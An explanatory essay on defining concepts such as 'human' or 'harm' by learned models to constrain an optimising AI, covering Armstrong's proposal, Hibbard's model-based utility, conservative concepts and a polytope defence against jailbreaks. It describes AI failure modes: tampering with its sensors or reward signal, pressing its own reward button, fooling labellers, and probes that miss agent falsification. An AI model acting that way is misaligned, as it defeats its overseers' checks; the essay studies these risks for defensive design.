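# Using learned models as constraints on what an optimising AI system may pursue

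## What it means to define a concept by a model

Defining a concept by a model means using a trained program, rather than a written rule, to decide what counts as "human", or "harm", or "what a careful person would do". In AI safety, designers tie an AI system's goals to the program's outputs to limit what the system may pursue. The idea is attractive because most people can recognise a clear case of harm, but nobody has written a definition of harm that holds up. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, described an early version in March 2015, and he and his readers identified many of its weaknesses at the time.

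### Objectives, proxies and constraints

Suppose a parcel company uses software to plan its drivers' rounds. The company wants satisfied customers, but satisfaction is slow and expensive to measure, so it has the software maximise the number of parcels that drivers mark as delivered before six o'clock. The number being maximised is the software's *objective*, and the search through possible rounds is the *optimiser*. The number is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for customer satisfaction. It works well enough until the search finds rounds so tight that drivers can finish them only by throwing parcels over hedges, which leaves customers dissatisfied.

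The company could respond with a *constraint*, a condition that a plan must meet no matter how many more deliveries breaking it would allow. Suppose the condition is that every parcel ends up in a safe place. Somebody then has to define a safe place. A porch is usually safe, but not in heavy rain, and a recycling bin is safe except on collection day. The company might collect photographs of doorsteps, ask staff to label them, and train an image classifier on the labels instead of writing all these rules down. The classifier is then a *concept model*, a learned model whose output the company treats as deciding whether something falls under the concept. It will sometimes accept an unsafe place (a *false acceptance*) and sometimes reject a safe one (a *false rejection*). If the company expands from the suburbs into a city, the classifier will have to judge lobbies and stairwells after training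 only on porches. This difference between the training cases and later ones is called *distribution shift*.

The planning software now looks for rounds that the classifier accepts, which are not always rounds that leave parcels safe. The more widely it searches, the more likely it is to find a round that the classifier accepts but that leaves parcels unsafe.

### Where written definitions give out

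The concept "human" is usually easy to apply. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong attributed the success of human rights partly to the fairly clear division that happens to exist between humans and everything else. People fight hardest over that division where it blurs, as with embryos, and the concept would be more complicated if Neanderthals had survived. A capable AI system could create many unclear cases by altering bodies or simulating minds, so a definition that relies on such cases being rare is a poor one to give it.

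Definitions of "harm" fail sooner. On the account that philosophers discuss most, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that must choose whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so on this account the drone did not harm them, yet most people would say that it did. Rival accounts define harming as causing an intrinsically bad state, but *Counterfactual harm* (2022) objects that somebody must then pick the level of wellbeing below which a state counts as bad.

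Beckers and his co-authors propose a fix, defining harm as an event causing someone a worse outcome than a default, which may vary with context. In one of their examples, a hospital's image-reading system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the system, which is more accurate overall. Under this definition, the two sides disagree about which default to use. They see this as a strength of the definition, and it probably is for analysing a dispute, but someone writing a constraint still has to choose the default.

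AI companies have tried writing longer statements of principles, which they call constitutions or model specifications. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts between such principles. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, put them to twelve leading language models, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The team also had three language models judge five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges faulted all five models on 0.7% of the requests where the models disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. A closer reading of such cases found principles that contradict each other. When the principles leave a choice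 unsettled in this way, annotators and training algorithms end up making it, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes.

Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, was 0.42. This counts against written rules, but it should also worry advocates of concept models, because the judges are learned models that read the same text and applied it differently. A vague word is still vague when a model defines it, but the model gives the designer an answer in every case, including cases where people would have none.

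### Football, humans and two AIs

Armstrong's proposal, which he called models as definitions, was one of a series of rough ideas from a solitary retreat on AI control, sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's *Recent AI control brainstorming by Stuart Armstrong* lists 16 results and describes them as varying in usefulness and polish. Armstrong reasoned that a superintelligent AI would work out good definitions whatever its goals. It would need a good definition of "human" to control people, and of "happy" to talk to them convincingly. The definitions would then exist inside the AI, but the people who most wanted them would have no access to them.

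We use the word "football" for both a match played by twenty-two people on grass and a computer game, which is an algorithm. The two share many features, such as two teams of eleven, a ball that obeys certain equations, and a field whose zones have different properties. A long enough list of these features becomes a model that covers both, and Armstrong suggested using that model as the definition of football. One might then judge a doubtful case, such as a kickabout in the street, by how much information it takes to turn a model of football into a model of the kickabout.

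Armstrong acknowledged that defining a concept by a model would not make anyone safe. An AI instructed to ensure that a World Cup takes place every four years could reorganise the universe to its liking and, every fourth year, produce something that technically fits the model but involves no humans. He claimed only that whatever fits a good enough model really is football. Such a model would predict the usual number of fouls, the uncertainty about the result and the rivalry among the players. It should also let an AI discuss any feature of the game with enthusiasts, train a team that could expect to win the World Cup, and program a successful video game. Better still, a module containing the model should give those abilities to another AI that knew nothing about football.

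A model used to protect people has to be a model of people, which would cover thought and emotion, weaknesses and social habits, the spread of personalities in the population, and how people see and change themselves. It would also contain almost every definition of "human" in use, because definitions come up in conversations, which the model has to predict.

The procedure uses two AIs. Designers give the first a single aim, to define "human" in whatever way makes its predictions most accurate, and have it store the definition in a separate module. During building and testing, people may correct this AI, especially on unusual cases, until it can predict their corrections. The designers then switch it off and plug the module into a second AI, whose goals refer to humans as the module defines them. The work is split because an AI that already had plans for humanity might benefit from a convenient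 definition of it, whereas the first AI aims only for accuracy.

All this assumes that a module can be cleanly separated from the AI that contains it. *Intelligence modules* credits Eric Drexler with the idea of building an AI from separable parts, each with one job, and warns that the main threat to this approach is that a part may contain more than its label suggests. For example, a language parser could turn out to be a general intelligence motivated to understand language, and installing the parser in a second AI would install that intelligence too. Alternatively, the parser might work only inside the AI it came from. The post suggests remedies, such as requiring the shortest program that does the job and adding noise so that the module has to cope with altered surroundings, and asks readers for better ones.

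Two companion proposals used the same kind of module for other purposes. One aimed to get honest answers from an AI. Any AI clever enough to deceive you has to model what you meant by your question and how you would understand each possible reply. If designers could extract those estimates, along with the AI's view of the truth, they could pick the reply whose meaning, as you would understand it, is closest to the truth. The other proposal, in *Values at compile time* (Armstrong, 2015), had the second AI use the module to interpret instructions in ordinary language. Armstrong called this extremely seductive but added, "I expect this approach to fail." Neither the module nor the use of a model as a definition had been rigorously defined yet, and several readings of an instruction might fit the model equally well. He therefore preferred instructions that, if misread, would lead to something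 pointless rather than something terrible. "Give humans something nice" seemed much safer to him than "give humans what they really want".

### Unfamiliar cases and new physics

The proposal deals with edge cases mainly by forbidding them. If a footballer had strange artificial limbs, people might argue for years about whether to let him play. The model's predictions would get worse because he is unlike anything it was trained on, and the AI would classify the match as "not football" or "similar to football, but not exactly". Armstrong recognised that the same rule, applied to humans, could keep society as it is now, so he suggested listing features of society, such as political beliefs, that the AI may allow to change. A model could also be too general or too specific to protect what people care about, so he proposed building several and counting as human whatever any one of them accepts.

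Under the rule, the AI must notice when its predictions have got worse. This is easy after a match, when the system can compare its forecast with the result. But a constraint has to be applied to a plan before anyone carries it out, so the system must estimate its own reliability in a situation it has never seen. Learned systems often carry on as before in such situations. The interview with AXRP includes a well-known example from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin that wins the level was always at the far right during training. The agents learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still went right, and nothing in their behaviour showed that the new levels were unfamiliar.

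Armstrong expected the cautious rule to help with ontological crises as well. In an ontological crisis, an AI discovers that the world is made of something other than it had supposed, and goals stated in the old terms lose their meaning. He argued that a model of football built on Newton's physics would still work after the discovery of relativity, because it would rule out games in which the ball moves fast enough for the difference to show. No player can kick the ball that fast, so the restriction would not exclude any real games. More generally, a high-level model does not depend on the low-level details of the world. The economic law of comparative advantage still held after physicists gave up Newton's physics, and humans should remain by far the best match for a model of humans under any physics.

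One reader doubted that the AI would have a model to carry over. The reader argued that all useful models simplify, and that an AI simplifies according to its goals, so a robot whose job is to make itself smarter has no need to represent happiness. The two-AI procedure partly answers this objection, because it gives the first AI the specific job of modelling people. By 2022 Armstrong himself was less confident. He told the AXRP podcast that concepts carry over well in physics because the underlying reality turned out to be simple, and that even there "temperature" split into two concepts, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot. He thought human values could probably be extended too, but that how hard this would be was a question more for experiment than for theory.

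### Objections from readers

The most basic complaint was that a model is an approximation, with some false acceptances and false rejections, that more data can improve, whereas a definition is fixed. Using a model as a definition therefore means declaring it correct and giving up on improving it. Armstrong replied that people are failing to define "human", and that an AI will probably have an excellent model of what being human involves, which is likely to be better than any definition people have written. This seems right, but it only supports using the model today and gives no reason to stop revising it.

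Another reader thought Armstrong was solving a hard problem to solve an easy one, because predicting what humans do is much harder than recognising them. The reader suggested counting everyone who is genetically human today, plus all descendants born without manipulation. Armstrong replied that such a rule might count a molar pregnancy (abnormal tissue from a failed conception) as a person, identical twins as one person, and a chimera, whose body mixes two genetic lines, as two. The rule would also have to distinguish a person from her amputated limb and cover manipulations that nobody has yet invented. He conceded that identifying people imperfectly is easier and safer than modelling them imperfectly. He likened it to the methods described in *crude measures*, which work only because of unspecified features of the world, as when politicians got an atomic bomb by giving physicists a lot of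 money. Such methods go wrong chiefly when an optimiser pushes them to an extreme.

Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour* contrasts one company's claim that it can "simulate real people with high accuracy" with a talk by the researcher Dokyun Lee, who attacked the use of language models as substitutes for human subjects. If Lee is right, the thorough model that Armstrong preferred to a crude one is still some way off.

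A third objection was that a model, once its training has stopped, may be applied to situations outside the domain that the training covered. The proposal's only defence is the rule that excludes whatever the model predicts badly, and that rule has the weakness shown by CoinRun. Armstrong later treated the problem of leaving the training domain as the central problem of AI alignment.

A reader of *Values at compile time* objected that a model of what people expect might contain "humans do not expect to find out that you misled them" where its designers wanted "humans do not expect you to mislead them". Both predict human behaviour about equally well, but only the second is useful as a constraint. Armstrong agreed that this could happen. He also accepted that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself matter morally, and said he had no solution.

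Since 2015 the first step has become much easier. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, written about OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, argued that designers would soon be able to ask a language model whether an outcome is good or bad and use its replies as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. They don't have to extract anything from the model's internals. Barnett treated getting an AI to care about the function's output as a separate problem. One critic replied that a few lines of code could also ring a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, which nobody would consider progress on alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, since a language model will answer far more questions than a stranger would, but the critic is right that getting the answers is only a start.

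A designer who wants to use concepts defined by learned models has to choose the model, decide how many unfamiliar cases to exclude from the concept, and connect the result to the AI's objective. The designer then has to estimate how much the model's errors affect the AI's behaviour and watch for an optimiser that exploits them. Two cautious designs try to limit the damage in advance, one by keeping the AI's actions close to what a trusted person would do and the other by vetoing actions based on a pessimistic estimate of their harm. The model will eventually need revising, and the designer has to do this without letting the AI steer the revision.

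## Choosing the model: five sources and what speaks for each

The parcel company trained its model of "a safe place" on labelled photographs of doorsteps, but it could have obtained one in at least four other ways. It could train a system to predict what customers and drivers would say about each doorstep. It could look for a model inside the planning software, which may already represent safety if it has learned to predict complaints. It could keep several rival theories of how parcels get lost, each giving a probability of loss for any doorstep. Or it could model where its most careful drivers leave parcels, without defining a safe place.

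| Source of the model | Data it needs | What it gets right cheaply | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of how people use the concept | Records of people talking and deciding, plus their corrections | Context, exceptions and ordinary usage | Predicts what people would say even when they are mistaken or deceived |
| Classifier or cost model | Cases that people have labelled or compared | Clear cases close to the training data | Relies on a feature that happened to accompany the label |
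| Concept inside the AI's own representation | Access to the AI's internals and some labelled examples | Distinctions that the AI has already learned | Picks out a neighbouring concept, or drifts as the AI learns |
| Set of hypotheses that each predict harm | Observations of the world and a starting probability for each hypothesis | A measure of doubt, from the spread of their predictions | Blocks harmless actions, or leaves out the true hypothesis |
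| Imitation of trusted behaviour | Records of trusted people at work | Precautions that nobody thought to write down | Copies people's mistakes and has little to go on in new situations |

A *cost model* estimates how much harm each action or answer would do, rather than giving a yes or no as a plain classifier does. The veto, one of the two cautious designs mentioned earlier, relies on a set of hypotheses, and the other design relies on an imitation.

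Armstrong's two-AI proposal used a predictor, which was attractive because a capable AI would build one anyway. In *models as definitions* he suggested requiring it to make several kinds of accurate prediction, such as what a person is about to say and what they will decide to do with their life. He also saw that a model of people today includes their current limits. If nobody now has anything approaching true freedom, an AI that keeps people within the model might improve technology and society without ever giving them more freedom.

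### Readings and their causes

*Conservative concept boundary*, a page from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a concept should cover the things that cause sensor readings. If a poisoned burrito and a safe one look identical in a photograph, a model that judges only the photograph has to accept both or reject both. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that an AI whose goal is a certain pattern of pixels might achieve it by putting a picture in front of its webcam. He asked for a demonstration of an algorithm that could fool its senses in this way but would still pursue only the real object.

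Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already worked out part of an answer. He was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and argued that an agent rewarded through its observations would use it. The agent in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) spends a training period learning a model of its environment. It then switches to a utility function, meaning a score that it tries to make as large as possible, which depends on the state of the environment as the model infers it. Designers don't know in advance what the model will contain, so they write specifications, such as "John Smith is healthy", and software matches these to structures in the model. The agent computes

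$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

where $h$ is its history of actions and observations, $q$ is the learned model and $z$ is a possible state of the environment. In other words, it averages the utility of every possible state, giving more weight to the states that its evidence makes more probable.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a switch, and the agent has a sensor that shows its position. At each step the agent bets on the switch's next position and scores 1 if it is right. The switch can change only at every fourth step, and then at random, so an agent that keeps watching wins three of every four bets and, on average, half of the rest. Its average score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its reading of the switch, but then it loses track of the real position and its average falls to 0.5. If its score depended on the reading instead, it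 could overwrite the reading to match every bet and average 1.

In his other example, the agent can't observe the variable that matters and has to infer it from two that it can. It again does best by leaving its sensors alone, because accurate estimates raise its expected utility. This incentive disappears in a perfectly predictable environment, where an agent that has learned the model no longer needs to observe. Hibbard also proved that his agent would not rewrite its utility function, since it would judge the change by its current one. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement and that nothing outside can read or alter its program.

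The designers still need a specification that matches the right thing in the model, and the model has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard gives the example of a man who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. If the utility function depends on what people value, an agent can also raise its score by changing the people. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this corrupting the reward generator, and proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another. Everitt and Hutter (2016) keep the reward signal but have the agent treat it as evidence about the utility function. They add a constraint on the agent's beliefs that removes the incentive to tamper with the signal, so designers don't need to list the possible forms of tampering.

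A set of hypotheses about the world is designed to assess what caused a sensor's readings, whereas a photograph classifier assesses the readings themselves. Extra sensors may narrow this gap. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that when an event really happens, several sensors agree for much the same reason as in trusted examples, whereas under tampering they agree for a different reason. Checking for this difference can't work with a single yes-or-no reading, and the paper calls the idea quite speculative even with several.

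### When a better AI learns a worse concept

The labels used to train a classifier are readings too. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background. It relates such errors to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument about a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and sees them point towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and no amount of further pointing would settle which.

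Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016) describes a case in which the ambiguity becomes dangerous. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The designers want the AI to learn "strawberry". But each label results from a chain running from the strawberry through the second person's eyes and judgement to her hand, and a concept from later in the chain fits the labels better. If she slips and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, "whatever gets the button pressed" explains the label and "strawberry" does not. Under that concept, a plastic strawberry that fools her is a success, and so is a small robot that runs over and presses the button itself. If the AI tests the concept by trying these tricks, the results will confirm it.

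A simple learner that can't model the labeller may well settle on the strawberry as the concept. A more capable one can fit the labels more closely by modelling the labeller, so its concept may go wrong only after the AI has passed its tests. Yudkowsky suggests requiring the learner to relate the label directly to the object, but he warns that a complicated enough description of the object could contain a disguised model of the labeller. Capping the description's complexity might prevent that. He proposes toy experiments in which the labeller makes regular mistakes and the AI can press the button.

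The other sources respond differently to a more capable AI. A predictor of what people would say plainly has the labeller's weakness, since it is built to predict people's verdicts. An imitation copies the trusted person more closely but doesn't become wiser than them. A set of hypotheses becomes more accurate as evidence accumulates, if it includes the true one. A concept inside the AI should benefit most, but only if the objective keeps referring to the same concept while the AI's representation changes. As Armstrong told AXRP, an AI becomes more capable partly by changing its model of the world, so becoming more capable can itself cause an ontological crisis.

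### The price of each error

If the company's classifier rejects a safe porch, a driver has to make a second trip, and if it accepts an unsafe one, a customer may lose a parcel. False acceptance is the worse error here, but false rejection is worse for a concept such as "human" that determines whom an AI protects. Armstrong was willing to count as human anything that any of several models accepted, because he expected the extra cases to lead to little more than wasted effort. A reader of Arbital's page suggested penalising false acceptances a hundred times as heavily as false rejections during training, and adding a penalty for complexity. Drawing a narrow boundary around the approved examples also guards against false acceptances.

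A model with a good overall score can still force a poor trade between false rejections and false acceptances. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on records of AI agents at work. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1% false alarms, it caught only 18.9%. To halve the false rejections, a designer using this probe as a constraint would therefore have to accept 81% of the bad runs instead of 43%.

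Errors do most damage when the optimiser and the concept model share them. If neither the planning software nor the classifier has any data on rubbish collection, the planner will propose recycling bins and the classifier will approve them. A concept taken from the AI's own representation is the most exposed, because it can't include a distinction that the AI has never learned. A separately trained classifier or an imitation is more independent, though less so if it starts from the same pre-trained model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) fits this worry, since a probe for lying has little to detect in a system that is wrong but not lying.

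### Finding "human flourishing" in a world model

Even so, an AI that predicts people well has probably learned many of the concepts designers would like to use. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designs modelled on the brain, has considered how to connect one of these concepts to the AI's motivation. In the design he discusses, the AI learns its world model from experience, and the programmers don't know in advance how the model will represent anything. One of his readers noted that a simple brain circuit can detect that an animal is eating sugar and reward it, but that nobody knows which part of a learned world model corresponds to "human flourishing".

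Byrnes proposed a method he called lousy but possibly workable. The AI watches many YouTube videos, and people label the moments that show human flourishing or in which somebody says "human flourishing". They use the labels to train a "thought assessor", a model that scores each of the AI's thoughts. The assessor should end up linked most strongly to the AI's own concept of human flourishing, and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. The programmers then reward the AI according to how strongly its thoughts activate the assessor.

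Byrnes sees serious problems with this. The AI's concept is a fuzzy bundle of associations that no future world will match perfectly. A powerful optimiser would look for the closest match, and might stop human society from ever changing or replace people with an endless game of *The Sims*. If the programmers freeze the assessor, it may point at something unrelated as the world model changes, so the AI might occasionally have to go back to labelled videos. A reader objected that once the AI became more intelligent, nobody could tell whether the assessor was generalising wrongly, and Byrnes agreed.

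Concepts that concern the AI's own conduct raise another difficulty, which he calls the first-person problem. A video of Alice deceiving Bob may teach the AI what deception is, but the designers want it to reject the thought "I will deceive", and a low score for Alice's behaviour doesn't obviously carry over to that thought. They could label the AI's own actions instead, but some of those actions might be dangerous, and the labels would not distinguish saying something dishonest from getting caught at it. Another reader suggested showing the AI labelled videos of itself and telling it to act so that people who saw its actions would call them honest. This turns the concept back into a prediction of what people would say, and a successful deception would also satisfy that aim.

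Designers could avoid the first-person problem by giving the AI only aims about the state of the world. Byrnes would rather keep first-person aims, at least until AI systems are very reliable. An AI that gives much more weight to harm it causes than to other harm would probably be cautious and do nothing when in doubt.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful that people will be able to recognise an AI's concepts. If you measure the light at many places in one area, the readings rise and fall together, and "daytime" is our name for the information they share. A learner could find the same pattern without being shown it. Wentworth expects an AI's unfamiliar concepts to be of this sort too, new to us in the way snow is new to someone raised in a desert. Byrnes replied that understanding a new concept doesn't settle whether we value it. If someone told him for the first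 time about emulated human minds and asked whether their welfare mattered, he would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy and notice how he felt. He doubted that a designer could separate this process from the rest of human reasoning.

Charlie Steiner, who has written about how an AI could learn human values, had raised a similar doubt about separating what a person wants from the rest of a model. The model that best predicts the world, which he calls the AI's native ontology, may contain only atoms, and no arrangement of atoms is simply the fact that Charlie wants to go to the gym. To represent this want, the AI needs a more abstract model in which Charlie has desires, and "go" and "gym" must be abstractions in that model too, which is why Steiner writes that "abstraction is contagious". The AI ends up modelling the world as Charlie sees it, just as a biologist might describe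 a tick's world as mostly things to climb and warm-blooded animals, which the tick recognises by smell and temperature.

What we want therefore exists only in this abstracted ontology. An AI might in principle translate it into a utility function over complete histories of the world, but the result would be too large to build or use. Steiner concluded that the AI's planner would have to keep using the abstract model, and that the two would become interdependent if designers trained them jointly. This is a strong objection to Armstrong's plan to detach a module and plug it into another AI, but a weaker one to a constraint that queries a model about one plan at a time. Someone still has to describe each plan in terms the model can use.

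### A safe region inside a language model

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, built a constraint inside existing language models. A language model turns each passage of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, so a passage corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method marks out a region of this space as safe. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a cut diamond, and each side, or facet, imposes a condition of the form

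$$\phi_k\cdot f\leq\xi_k$$

where $f$ is a list of features computed from the activations, $\phi_k$ gives the direction of the facet and $\xi_k$ its threshold. A point is safe only if it meets the condition for every facet. The shape draws on a result by Lindner and colleagues, who showed that examples of safe behaviour are enough to construct a cautious estimate of the safe region, because any mixture of them is safe too when the constraints are linear.

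Training requires only passages labelled safe or unsafe. The team ran each passage through the language model and recorded the activations of one layer at the final token, the last unit of text. A small extra network, the concept encoder, turned these into features, few of which were active at once. Training then adjusted the facets so that, as far as possible, safe passages met every condition with room to spare and each unsafe passage broke the one assigned to it. The software checks the activations before the language model writes each new token. If they lie outside the polytope, it searches for the smallest change that would bring them inside.

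The researchers tested the method against nine kinds of attack that try to make a language model produce harmful text. For each model, they trained the polytope on examples of the three most effective attacks, holding one out for testing. They also trained an ordinary neural network of the same size to classify passages, and used it to adjust activations in the same way.

| Language model | Attacks succeeding without the polytope | Attacks succeeding with it | Polytope's accuracy as a classifier | Ordinary network's accuracy |
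|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 91.24% | 97.28% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 90.82% | 92.90% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 83.96% | 87.56% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, barely changed. The ordinary network classified passages more accurately on all three models, but the polytope gave the better defence. Accuracy on held-out examples is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to use as a constraint, and a designer should also compare how the candidates perform under attack.

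In a separate comparison on Ministral, attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time without the concept encoder and 1.7% with it. The facets became partly specialised. On a collection of 330,000 sentences in 14 categories of harm, one facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying, although the training labels were only "safe" or "unsafe". Adding facets improved defence up to about 20 for Llama2 and 30 for the other models, but many facets were rarely active.

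Under many attacks, the constrained Ministral model produced incoherent text. Chen and colleagues also can't guarantee that the learned region is safe. The attacks came from outside the model, so the experiments don't show what would happen if training rewarded the language model for finding harmful text that stays inside that region. Because the method works on the model's own representation, it can't reject an action for a harm that the model doesn't represent. Relatedly, Rane and colleagues warn that a machine may arrange its representations much as people do without using the concepts in the same way.

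### Detecting a missing concept

The labels may also leave out a concept that affects the answer. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this in concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a set of named concepts and then predict an outcome from those estimates alone. Suppose a navigator believes the Earth is flat and tracks their distance from the North and South Poles, expecting one distance to grow as the other shrinks. If they descend towards the centre of the round Earth, they get closer to both poles at once. They have no concept of depth, so the two concepts they know appear to contradict each other.

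The test looks for the same pattern in a model's activations. It represents each named concept as a direction, and compares these with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into recurring features without using labels. Suppose $Z_{rl}$ is the similarity between two named concepts, $r$ and $l$, while $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ are their similarities to an unnamed feature $j$. The three are "frustrated" when

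$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl})\neq\operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}S_{lj}).$$

In the navigator's case, the two distances oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Depth opposes both, so the product on the right is positive.

The researchers gave more weight to directions that strongly affected the predictions of a separate, unrestricted model, especially where that model's predictions were uncertain. The weighting proved necessary. In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, the weighted measure was significantly higher for the round one (p = 0.0054), while ordinary geometric similarity did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.118). The team then generated 600 artificial datasets. Bottleneck models were less accurate when the missing concept conflicted with the known ones than when it reinforced them. Unrestricted models did about equally well in both cases, so the conflict had evidently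 hurt the bottleneck models without making the task itself harder.

The team also tried the method on real data. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines from positive and negative sentiment, without using the intensity of the sentiment. The other was to tell gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, without using the wing pattern. Adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two in both tasks, but the result was only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.0488), and the researchers knew in advance which concept was missing. The supporting theory also assumes linear relationships and normally distributed concepts. A designer of a harm classifier could use the test to find unnamed features worth inspecting, but a person would still have to work out what each feature means and whether it belongs in the definition of harm.

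## Drawing the boundary of the concept narrowly

Many rules fit any given set of labels, and most learning methods favour a simple one, which may be too broad. Arbital gives an example in which someone has a category in mind and tells you that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", but it also includes −1 and $9^{999}$, which have little else in common with the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19", which is slightly more complicated, includes seven. A list of just 3, 5, 13 and 19 is narrower still, but it isn't a simple rule and it excludes every number that wasn't already given as an example.

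A *conservative concept* is a rule that is simple and also admits as few cases as possible. These aims conflict. For example, narrowing "odd number" to exclude 9 and 15 requires the extra idea of a prime number, and there is no agreed way to weigh added complexity against a narrower rule. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine showing an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a new screwdriver. With the simplest concept, it might make a minute one, because small screwdrivers are cheap to make. With the smallest concept, which admits only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, it can't make any, because it can't copy one to the precision of the scan. Taylor and colleagues were not sure that the concepts in between form a natural kind.

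A classifier that only sorts the numbers people mention will rarely encounter $9^{999}$, but an optimiser rewarded for finding large members of the category will seek out numbers like it. Taylor and her co-authors quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that if the objective ignores some variables, the optimiser will often set them to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something we care about.

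### Burritos and plans

Arbital's *burrito problem* is to get an AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The designers show it five burritos as good examples and five other things as bad ones. None of the bad examples is poisoned, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't exclude poison. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, but the AI might then use ricin, and after that radioactive iodine-131. With a conservative concept, they shouldn't have to list poisons, because the five good burritos contain none and a narrow rule around them would exclude every poison. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five at the molecular level.

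Plans can be conservative too. An AI asked for a burrito could buy ingredients and cook them, or it could build nanomachinery to assemble one. A conservative planner would buy and cook the ingredients because most burritos are made that way. Conservative planning is also a useful backup for other safeguards. Suppose a rule against large side effects has a loophole that allows a plan to turn all matter within reach into pink cars. Some step of that plan, such as taking stars apart for materials, will be unlike the steps of plans that people have approved before, so a conservative planner would avoid it.

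Sometimes an unusual plan is the best one. Instead of restricting itself to ordinary steps, the AI could flag the unusual step and wait for a person to check it. This keeps more good plans available, but it depends on the person understanding the step. Someone who gets a hundred flags a day will also probably stop reading them.

A narrow boundary doesn't fix a badly chosen concept. One very early proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The usual worry is that the AI would fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces. With a conservative concept, it might accept only smiles on real human heads that are feeling pleasure, and with conservative planning, it might produce them using existing drugs such as heroin. Arbital correctly calls this closer to the intended goal, but nobody would want it.

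### Why not leave it to the learner?

A heavy penalty on false acceptances, which a reader of Arbital suggested, may not achieve the same thing. The reply to the reader was that training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. A penalty only has an effect when a false acceptance occurs in training. If the data contain no poisoned burritos, a learner that would accept one is never penalised for it, however large the penalty.

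The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) raised a more basic doubt by separating two situations. In the first, designers hope that the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended, which he felt hopeless about. In the second, they have a process that can judge, given enough time, what counts as a burrito, and the AI only has to avoid mistakes. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will then make definite burritos because those reliably earn the reward, so the designers would not need to do any special work on conservatism.

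Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal standard that covers every poison. He also asked what would stop the AI from seizing the reward channel, or from using a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that this depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If the judge checks only 1% of the burritos, it can put fifty times as many resources into each check as the producer put into the burrito. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the producer would probably be enough. He called finding a winning strategy for the judge the biggest open problem for his approach.

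Christiano's argument is convincing where a good judge exists. The parcel company, for example, can wait a day and find out whether a parcel was stolen. If nobody could detect a plan's harm in time, the designers must again extend a concept from examples, and a narrow boundary is then at least a precaution with little downside.

### A classifier that declines unfamiliar cases

Jessica Taylor, who led the survey with the screwdriver example, also worked out a rule for when to trust a classifier trained on cases from a known distribution $p_{\text{train}}$. The classifier's mistakes have some cost $c(x)$ in each case $x$. The designers choose units so that the average cost over the training distribution is at most 1, but they don't know which cases the cost comes from.

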